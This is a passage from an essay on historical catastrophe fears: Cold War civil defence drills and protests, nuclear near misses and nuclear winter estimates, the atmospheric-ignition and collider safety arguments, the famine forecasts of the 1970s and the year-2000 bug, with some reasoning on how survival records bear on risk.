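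This is good evidence that the President didn't believe the official reassurance, but weaker evidence about why the drills existed, since many of the people who ran them may have believed in them. Officials were also not consistently reassuring. In March 1955 Peterson told senators that once missiles could carry hydrogen bombs, everybody "had all better dig and pray". The government also published imaginary death tolls in the millions, which it would hardly have done if it had only wanted to make nuclear war seem tolerable.

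Civil defence is also neither impossible nor unnecessary in places that an attack endangers but does not destroy. A town fifty miles downwind of a destroyed city might still have running water but be covered in dangerous fallout, and its people could save themselves by staying inside. According to FEMA, sheltering downwind of a single explosion near the ground could spare hundreds of thousands of people a significant dose of radiation. The case for civil defence is strongest for one bomb or a few, and much weaker for an attack like the one imagined in the 1956 exercise, in which 97 hydrogen bombs fell on 52 cities and few places would have been left to send help.

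The advice to duck was sound for many people, and the drills could have saved many lives at the edges of the damaged area. The promise that the country would survive a nuclear war much as before was less sound, and Eisenhower had stopped believing it by 1955.

### The protests

In 1955 New York State made it an offence not to take cover during the Operation Alert drill, punishable by a fine of up to $500 and a year in jail. According to PBS's *Operation Alert*, 27 people (28 by the press's count) sat on benches in Manhattan's City Hall Park when the sirens sounded that June. The protesters, who included Dorothy Day of the Catholic Worker movement, said that the government was only pretending it could protect people from a full-scale attack. Police arrested them, and they received suspended sentences.

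The pacifists came back every year but attracted little notice until 1960, when a group of young mothers took over much of the organising. They asked supporters to wear their best clothes and bring their children, and hundreds of people came, including the novelist Norman Mailer. About 2,500 came in 1961, and there were further protests in other states and on college campuses. The government cancelled Operation Alert for good in 1962. The protests may have helped, but official policy had also moved on to fallout shelters, and spending fifteen minutes indoors did little to prepare people for two weeks in a basement.

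Civil defence also caused argument in Britain when the government published *Protect and Survive* in May 1980. Officials had planned to release the booklet only when war looked likely, but press interest led them to publish it early. It explained how to build a refuge inside the house from doors and bags of earth, and how to stock it for fourteen days. The historian E. P. Thompson replied with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which had been small for years, grew rapidly. Many readers concluded from the instructions that the government thought a nuclear war could be fought and survived, much as New York's protesters had concluded from the sirens.

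### How much a drill reveals about a danger

The death toll in an exercise depends on how many bombs the planners assume will fall. The 8.2 million deaths projected in the 1955 exercise followed from the cities and weapons the planners chose. The figure is therefore an estimate of what one particular attack would do, and it doesn't measure how likely that attack was. The same limit applies to the results of disaster exercises that AI companies hold.

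Exercises are more informative about how people and governments would respond. Operation Alert showed that many people ignored the sirens, and that the governor of New York still didn't know what Washington expected of him. It also seems to have changed Eisenhower's mind about whether anyone could manage a nuclear war. A government could have acted on these findings whether the chance of war was large or small.

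The amount of drilling is a poor guide to the size of a danger. People practise when an easy action would help, as in an earthquake. They don't practise when the danger seems trivial or when nothing would help. Operation Alert began when the Soviet Union had a few hundred nuclear warheads at most. It ended in the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and nobody revived it in the 1980s, when the Soviet stockpile reached about 40,000.

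A drill that looks silly is not evidence of a false alarm. Bert the Turtle looks ridiculous today partly because no bomb fell, and the drills had little to do with that. Nuclear war was a concentrated risk, because only a handful of governments and their armed forces could decide to start one. Their actions are the evidence for how close they came to it.

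## Nuclear war since 1949: near misses and what survival shows

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war since August 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second country with the bomb. But officers on one side have several times seen what looked like the start of one. The best-known cases involve a Soviet submarine near Cuba in 1962, an American warning centre in 1979 and a Soviet one in 1983. Historians still disagree about how close each came to causing a war.

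### The submarine B-59, October 1962

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. Three weeks later President Kennedy announced a blockade of the island, and American ships and aircraft set out to force the submarines to the surface. They hunted one, B-59, for three days and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface.

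Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (1997), he recalled temperatures of 50°C in the compartments and over 60°C near the diesels, too little drinking water, and sailors fainting. Contact with headquarters was unreliable, so the crews followed the crisis through bits of American public radio.

B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October with flat batteries, among an aircraft carrier and nine destroyers. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, dazzled the men there with searchlights and fired cannon past the boat. The National Security Archive (2022), an American research institute that publishes declassified documents, takes its account of the next few minutes largely from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines. By that account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war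 had begun, ordered an urgent dive and told his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He couldn't get below because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

Vadim Orlov, who ran the boat's radio intercept unit, gave a different account, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). He said the outburst came before the submarine surfaced. Savitsky shouted that they would sink the Americans and die doing it, then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface. Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in 1997 he did not mention a nuclear torpedo or say that he had restrained the captain, and he called the first press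 report of the incident an attempt to defame Soviet commanders. He conceded only that a captain might have dived by instinct, and that nobody would then have asked whether the aircraft was firing at the boat or alongside it.

The popular story in which three officers voted and Arkhipov alone refused goes beyond both accounts. It is also unclear what Savitsky was allowed to do, because the standing orders that Arkhipov quoted let a captain answer an armed attack with conventional weapons but didn't mention nuclear ones. One nuclear explosion at sea would not have led inevitably to all-out war, since Kennedy would still have had to choose a response. But none of the witnesses disputes that an exhausted captain who could not reach Moscow had a nuclear weapon on board and good reason to think he was under fire.

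### The American warning of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the President would have directed a nuclear war, although he was not on board.

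In November 1979, NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow got onto the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that his investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, had warned of serious problems with NORAD's new computers, but the Air Force accepted the system in September 1979.

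Officers recognised the mistake because they could check other instruments. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, while radars track the missile itself, and some of these sensors send their data directly to each command post as well as through NORAD. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, described the sequence in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none. Officers noticed such anomalies within a minute and declared the warning false in under six. According to Brown, no American nuclear forces went on higher alert.

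Other accounts are more alarming. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that launch crews for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to be confident that there was no attack. The headline of a later National Security Archive posting says nearly the opposite, that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack "was underway". Brown had an interest in reassuring the President, but he was writing within two weeks of the event with the records in front of him. A preliminary warning to the crews is compatible with his claim if nobody formally raised the alert level.

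The most famous story about the November 1979 false alarm may actually describe the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report an attack. In a second call, Brzezinski heard that it involved 2,200 missiles. He let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. In a third call, he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account follows Gates in dating this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 1980. June seems more likely because the November warning appeared shortly before nine in the morning, according to PBS, and the June one at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. In June a faulty chip was also replacing zeros with twos in NORAD's messages, which would explain a number like 2,200.

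Brown had told President Carter that a rule against connecting test computers to the live system without warning made a repeat of the November incident impossible. The chip, which cost 46 cents, failed in an unrelated way seven months later, and bomber crews started their engines. A Senate inquiry, Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), concluded that the June incidents had brought the United States nowhere near war. It also counted how often officers had met to assess warning data between January 1979 and June 1980:

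| Type of conference | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine, about events that posed no threat | 3,703 |
| To evaluate a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment, with more senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack, with the President | 0 |

The filter worked very well, but in peacetime. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that officers might have reacted worse if a false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, since one of the four threat assessments took place on 15 March 1980, when Soviet submarines fired four missiles in training and one seemed to be on an unusual course.

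Soviet leaders also worried about false warnings. Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the November incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint to his superior, Brzezinski, as the opening of a propaganda campaign. When journalists asked whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, a defence official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as his own.

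### The Soviet warning of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet satellites falsely detected the launch of one American missile, then four more. The usual explanation is that their sensors registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket flames. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the warning was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he reasoned that the Americans would start a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing.

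Stanislav Petrov's decision probably did not prevent a retaliatory nuclear strike, although the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* repeats the common view that it did. The Soviet Union was unlikely to launch its missiles on a satellite warning alone. Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with their surviving missiles, and in the 1980s they were working towards launching while the first warheads were landing. Both plans required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil first. The computer also automatically sent its warning to at least three higher command centres, each of which could have recognised the error. At worst, the General Staff might have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces to fire.

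Petrov still stopped a dangerous error at the first opportunity, and he could not know how his superiors would have responded to it. The episode was a near miss, but several more things would have had to go wrong for it to end in war.

### From burning cities to famine

How bad such a war would have been depends partly on smoke. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues argued in *Science* that the smoke from burning cities could darken and chill much of the Earth. They called the effect nuclear winter, and it would work in four steps:

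1. **Fires.** The heat of the explosions sets cities alight. Where there is enough to burn, separate fires merge into a firestorm, as they did at Hiroshima.
2. **Soot.** The fires send up black smoke. Rain washes it out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Smoke that reaches the stratosphere, more than about ten kilometres up, is above the rain. Sunlight warms it there and lifts it higher still, so it can stay for years.
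3. **Sunlight.** The soot absorbs sunlight before it reaches the ground. The surface cools, less water evaporates and less rain falls.
4. **Harvests.** Growing seasons shorten and crops fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

A 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues gives the most widely cited estimates of the resulting famine. The researchers combined a climate model with crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would be without food by the end of the second year.

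| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States–Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures assume that international trade in food stops, that people eat half the grain now fed to animals, and that each country gives a bare survival ration to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. Switching to hardier crops would lower the figures, while fighting over food would raise them. The weapon size assumed in the middle row is also rather pessimistic, since most Indian and Pakistani warheads are probably well below 100 kilotons.

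The main dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war with 100 small weapons and found that very little would, so the climate would barely change. Alan Robock, a co-author of the famine study, and others replied that the simulation had used a thinly built suburb of Atlanta with too little to burn and had stopped the fire too early. Real fires have supported both sides. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed low, and the widespread cooling that Sagan had warned of didn't happen. But smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 rose to about 23 kilometres as the sun heated it, as the theory predicts. Nobody has measured how much fuel a modern city would supply to a firestorm, so the famine estimates could be far too high. The direct deaths don't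 depend on the soot, and hundreds of millions of them would be a global catastrophe even without a famine.

In 1983 Paul Ehrlich and other biologists wrote that they could not rule out human extinction after a nuclear war. Most researchers now think extinction very unlikely. Even in the worst case that Xia and colleagues modelled, well over a billion people have enough to eat, many of them far from any likely target. To cause extinction, a war would have to kill every surviving group, including those with farmland, fisheries and stored food in the southern hemisphere. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at about one in a thousand. His estimate is a personal judgement, and whether the survivors would recover is much harder to study than the war's effects on the weather.

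### What seventy-seven years show

If the chance of nuclear war between two nuclear powers is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting from 1949 to 2026 without one is (1 − p)⁷⁷. The third column below shows how much those 77 years without such a war should have changed the view of someone who thought three values of p equally likely in 1949.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no war in 77 years | Probability of this value, starting from one third | Chance of war in the next 50 years |
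|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 62% | 5% |
| 1% | 46% | 31% | 39% |
| 3% | 10% | 6% | 78% |

The record is strong evidence against the highest value. If the yearly risk were above about 3.8 per cent, the world would have had less than one chance in twenty of avoiding nuclear war until now. But the record is only twice as likely under a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as under one of 1 per cent, so someone who already found the higher figure more plausible, perhaps because of the near misses, could reasonably still think so. The choice matters because a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent implies a 5 per cent chance of war over the next half-century, while 1 per cent implies a 39 per cent chance.

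The yearly risk has certainly varied. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If the risk was 30 per cent in 1962 and 0.1 per cent in every other year, the chance of no war would be about 65 per cent. A steady risk of 0.56 per cent a year gives the same result, so we can't use the absence of war to distinguish the two histories. But they lead to very different forecasts. If the risk is steady, every year is equally dangerous, but if crises account for most of it, the chance of war depends on how often governments get into crises and how they behave in them.

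The nuclear threat has also changed since 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union had few bombs then and tens of thousands by the 1980s, and seven more countries have nuclear weapons today. Governments learn from crises, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up a direct line after the Cuban missile crisis, but missiles also left them less time to decide. A long run of safe years under one set of conditions is therefore weaker evidence of safety under another.

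### The survivors' view

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom raised a deeper difficulty in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Nobody can look back on a catastrophe that left no observers, so the histories that people are able to study contain too few of them. This is the observer selection effect. They gave a simple model. Let P be the true chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the chance that observers would exist today if it had. The chance that today's observers find the catastrophe in their past is then

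PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening (P) and observers have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it (Q). Only about 9 per cent of observers alive to check would find a catastrophe in their past. If they took that as the true frequency, they would underestimate the danger more than fivefold. As Q approaches zero, their chance of finding no catastrophe approaches 100 per cent, however large P is.

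Their main examples were asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, and not everyone accepts the argument even for those. The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), denies that the effect biases estimates in this way. Survivors can observe only their own survival, but survival was still more likely if the danger was small. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could not have observed anything else, but is right to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss. On this view, people should count their existence as evidence too, and the ordinary calculation still works. The disagreement is over whether to treat one's own existence as evidence or take it for granted, which philosophers have not settled.

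Nuclear war is a weak case for the effect, because historians would probably have survived to record it. If Q is the chance that any observers remain, it is close to 1 and the correction almost disappears. The correction is larger if it depends on how many people survive. Suppose that every nuclear war would have left a fifth of the population alive, roughly as in the worst famine estimate, and that people should reason as though they had been picked at random from everyone alive in 2026 in all the histories that might have happened. The chance of finding no war in the past then rises from 46 to 81 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and from 10 to 35 per cent if it is 3 per cent. The absence of war would still be evidence for lower risks, but much weaker evidence.

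### Was the danger overstated?

Mueller doubted the danger of nuclear war long before he wrote about AI. In a 1988 article, *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, he argued that the great powers would have avoided a third world war even without the bomb. They remembered the second, the victors were broadly content with what they had, and Soviet leaders hoped to spread communism through revolutions rather than by invading the West. He compared nuclear and conventional war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and from a fifth-floor one. The higher jump is more frightening, but people who are reasonably happy with life won't jump from either. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he added that alarm about the bomb had itself done harm by justifying vast arsenals and the invasion of Iraq.

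Mueller explains well why no leader chose to start a nuclear war. The near misses involve a different danger, because a false warning or a misread signal can start a war that nobody wants. Mueller's answer is that a warning can do harm only if people believe it, and people in a stable world find such warnings hard to believe. Petrov doubted his computer partly because the attack it reported made no sense.

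This answer is much weaker for a crisis. In October 1962 an attack did make sense, and if Ketov is right, Savitsky immediately believed one was under way. Leaders were also less cautious than Mueller's argument requires. On 26 October Fidel Castro wrote to Nikita Khrushchev urging a Soviet nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. Khrushchev was appalled, but he had put nuclear missiles there and sent the submarines.

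The safeguards have the same weakness. If three separate checks each miss one false warning in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand if their failures are independent. In a crisis they may not be, because the same fear affects the duty officer, the general and the president. The hundreds of false warnings that officers caught in quiet years are therefore weak evidence of how the checks would perform in a crisis. Mueller is probably right that many people exaggerated the chance of war in an ordinary year, but the total danger since 1949 could still have been large if most of it came from a few weeks.

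### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, it had 12,241, of which about 9,600 were in military stockpiles and the rest were waiting to be dismantled. Russia and the United States owned nearly nine-tenths of the total. About 3,900 warheads were on missiles or at bomber bases, close to the number in the worst famine scenario. Of those 3,900, about 2,100 were ready to launch at short notice.

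The long decline came mostly from taking apart old weapons, and it may be ending. The institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads and had been adding about 100 a year since 2023. India had about 180 and Pakistan about 170. In May 2025 the two countries fought each other for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones.

Arms control has fared worse than the totals suggest. The treaty that banned American and Russian land-based missiles of intermediate range ended in 2019. New START, the last treaty to limit the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, allowed each 1,550 deployed warheads. On-site inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty permitted only one extension, which ran out on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but this would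 not have brought back the inspections. Both countries keep spare warheads in storage and could load many of them onto existing missiles and bombers.

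## Three fears that ended without catastrophe: atmospheric ignition, mass famine and the year-2000 bug

Nuclear war is still possible, but three other catastrophes feared in the twentieth century did not happen. Physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, a biologist forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and programmers warned that computers would fail everywhere on 1 January 2000. Sceptics about AI often cite such cases together, although they ended well for different reasons.

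### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a larger weapon. A fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, would heat heavy hydrogen until its light nuclei fused and released still more energy. It then occurred to him that air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei can also fuse. If the bomb made them fuse, the heat might ignite the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread across the planet.

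Oppenheimer took the train to consult Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago part of the project. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men thought only further experiments could confirm that the atmosphere would not ignite. Hans Bethe meanwhile calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023).

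The best-known calculation came later, in August 1946, when Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a secret report at Los Alamos. They asked whether burning nitrogen would gain heat faster than it lost it:

1. **Heat gained.** The rate at which each nucleus gains energy from fusion is ½ × n × σv × Q. Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is their relative speed (with σv averaged over all collisions), and Q is the energy of one fusion. Nobody had measured σ, so the authors assumed that any two nuclei energetic enough to touch would fuse. For Q they took 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic reaction they thought likely.
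2. **Heat lost.** Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them. Electrons give off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects them, and because air is transparent to these X-rays, the energy escapes.
3. **The balance.** The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. The authors called the loss divided by the gain the safety factor, so any value above 1 means that the fire goes out.

According to the report's abstract, reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses "always overcompensate the gains". But the safety factor fell as the temperature rose, to a low of only about 1.6.

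That margin was uncomfortably small, but it applied only at a temperature of around 10 MeV, or more than a hundred billion degrees. A nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees. The bomb would also have had to heat a large volume of air at once. Fast particles from the fusion reactions travel about 57 metres before they give up their energy, so a smaller hot region would lose heat through its surface. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material, even if all the energy went into the air. The paper estimated that at most 1 per cent would. The first atomic bomb, tested in New Mexico in July 1945, fissioned about one kilogram.

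"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" still allowed that the air might burn in some more complicated way it had not considered. Even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. The paper called further work "highly desirable" because its argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

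### How sure were they in 1945?

Bethe told Horgan that the idea of igniting the atmosphere was "absolute nonsense" and that this was perfectly clear before the test. In a comment published with the interview, the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by then and played down the doubts of 1945. Teller's letters support Wellerstein. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions about the first test relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Before the test, Fermi had jokingly taken bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought it had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

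Compton gave the only well-known odds. According to a 1959 magazine interview, he approved the test after calculations put the chance of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Other accounts of the interview give three in a million. The 1946 report contains no such probability, and Bethe said Compton had never seen his calculations.

A very small number of this kind also has a general weakness, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out formally. A calculation gives the chance of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The full chance is then

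P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the published figure.

Bomb designers did make mistakes like this. The Castle Bravo bomb was more powerful than they predicted because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not react. Konopinski and his colleagues had protected themselves better by overestimating the danger wherever they were unsure, so an error would have had to outweigh all their overestimates to change their conclusion.

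Ord and colleagues point out that independent arguments reduce the remaining doubt, and physicists supplied several. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The physicist Alexander Zucker and his colleagues, who were not told what the measurement was for, found that the nuclei fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. Teller also asked a group under Gregory Breit to redo the calculation before the first hydrogen bomb test, and the group reached essentially the same conclusion.

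In 1975 an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* revived the fear, and the government asked the Livermore weapons laboratory to check again. The laboratory's director, Batzel (1975), described a simulated 375-megaton explosion in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. The simulation assumed reaction rates far above the measured ones, yet the air stopped burning after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. Even a sea of pure heavy water would not keep burning. Batzel also pointed out that stars have held hot nitrogen for billions of years, and that nobody had seen it burn abnormally fast. Two of his physicists later calculated that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain and a bomb of about 20 million megatons.

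### Colliders and cosmic rays

Physicists relied more heavily on evidence from nature when people feared particle colliders. In 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island was due to start, a letter to *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. People also worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. The laboratory commissioned a study, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which found no reason to delay.

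The main evidence that particle colliders were safe was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) applied this argument to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva. They calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the collider's effective energy have struck the Earth since it formed. The collider's two main detectors were expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions each over their lifetime, so cosmic rays had already caused about a hundred thousand times as many on Earth alone.

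Ellis and colleagues discuss a gap in the comparison. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep much of the ray's speed and might fly through the Earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough to stay. They answer that the Earth would stop even a fast black hole if it were electrically charged, and that white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived cosmic rays, are dense enough to stop an uncharged one.

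They also avoid the observer selection effect, because astronomers would notice if dense stars kept disappearing. This argument doesn't work for one last scenario, in which a collision tips empty space into a lower-energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, because it would destroy the astronomers too. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to estimate this risk instead. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster reached them. The Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that such a disaster strikes a given place less than once in a billion years on average.

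### The famines forecast for the 1970s

The fear of mass famine was about population, though sceptics often list it among technological panics. Technology was involved mainly because medicine had cut death rates faster than birth rates fell. James Lewis of CSIS quotes a 1964 claim in the *New Republic* that the world had entered an age of famine, and replies that it entered an age of obesity instead.

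The most famous forecast of mass famine is in *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich. He wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, regardless of any emergency programmes begun immediately. He also said that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

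Ehrlich had some evidence. The world's population of 3.5 billion was growing by about 2 per cent a year, fast enough to double in 35 years. India had just suffered two severe droughts and depended on American wheat. Ehrlich doubted that it could ever feed itself. He also praised a proposal by the brothers William and Paul Paddock to stop sending food aid to countries they considered beyond saving, including India.

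The death rate fell instead, from 12 or 13 per thousand people in the late 1960s to about 10 by 1980. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere did kill a few million people in the 1970s, but the worst famine of the century had already happened, in China between 1959 and 1961, when perhaps 30 million people died. Undernourishment kills many more people than famine does, mostly small children who die of infections, and over half a century those deaths probably run into the hundreds of millions. But undernourishment was an old problem that was slowly shrinking, not the sudden new one Ehrlich had predicted.

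Ehrlich was wrong mainly because harvests grew faster than the population. Traditional wheat grows tall, and if farmers give it a lot of fertiliser, the heavy ears topple the stalks. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, bred short, stiff varieties that stayed upright and put more of their growth into grain. Breeders in the Philippines did the same for rice. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The world's average cereal yield was about 1.7 tonnes per hectare when Ehrlich wrote and is a little over 4 today.

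This was a deliberate effort, but Ehrlich's book did not prompt it. The Rockefeller Foundation had started the Mexican programme in 1943, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of the new seed in 1966. India's record 1968 harvest was ripening as the book went to press. Earlier warnings of famine deserve more of the credit, since fear of hunger was one reason foundations and governments paid for the research. Borlaug himself worried about population growth. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he described the new crops as a temporary success that gave humanity a breathing space.

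Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in *Science* in 2003 that, without the new varieties, yields in developing countries in 2000 would have been about a fifth lower and people there would have eaten 13 to 14 per cent fewer calories. That would have meant much more hunger, and in bad years probably more famine. This is still far less than Ehrlich forecast, partly because in their model farmers plough more land and countries import more food. Famine also depends on more than the size of the harvest. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Bangladesh had more food per head in 1974, its famine year, than in the years on either side. Floods had left rural labourers without work, so they couldn't afford food.

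Birth rates fell too, from about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two today, but too late to explain why the mass famine predicted for the 1970s didn't happen. The world's population still grew by nearly a billion between 1968 and 1980. Researchers disagree about how much family planning programmes contributed to the fall in birth rates. The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that women mostly have about as many children as they want, so contraceptives alone change little. In the Matlab district of Bangladesh, however, health workers took contraceptives door to door in some villages, and fertility there ended up about 15 per cent lower than in the villages they didn't visit. Fear of overpopulation also did serious harm. India's government sterilised some 8 million people in 1976–77, many of them under pressure or by force. China introduced its one-child policy in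 1980, after most of the fall in its birth rate had already happened.

### The year-2000 bug

Early computers had little memory, so programmers saved space by writing 1965 as 65, and they kept doing so long after memory became cheap. For somebody born in 1935, a program that worked out ages by subtraction would get 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999, but 00 − 35 = −35 in 2000. Depending on how the programmer had written the next step, the machine might then reject the record, drop the minus sign or stop. A similar fault had already occurred in 1992, when Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who was 104, received an invitation to join a kindergarten class because her birth year, 1888, was recorded as 88.

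The errors were individually easy to correct, but programmers had to find them in billions of lines of old code and in the chips that controlled lifts, pumps and power stations. They could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but expensive. Or they could use a "window", a rule that the years 00 to 19, for example, belonged to the new century. This was cheaper but only postponed the problem. On 1 January 2020 parking meters in New York stopped accepting cards, apparently because somebody had chosen 2020 as the cut-off.

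People worried most that the year-2000 bug might make more systems fail on the same day than engineers could repair. Hardly any experts expected the end of civilisation, though survivalists did. The Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a severe world recession at 70 per cent. The research firm Gartner forecast that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. The US Department of Commerce put the American cost at about $100 billion, or $360 per person. Russian officers came to Colorado to watch missile-warning screens with American officers over the New Year, so that nobody would mistake a computer fault for an attack.

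Very little happened. Card readers in British shops had failed a few days early because they checked dates four days ahead. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a film recorded as a hundred years overdue. The Pentagon lost the use of some spy satellites for several hours because of a faulty repair. The most serious known failure was at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and therefore their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received the wrong result, and nobody noticed for months.

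Many people then asked whether the money had been wasted. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of it had. Italy, Russia and South Korea had started late or spent much less than the United States, Britain or Australia, yet they had little more trouble. Small firms and schools that had done almost nothing also had little more trouble than those that had prepared. If unrepaired computers had been so dangerous, these countries and organisations should have had many more failures.

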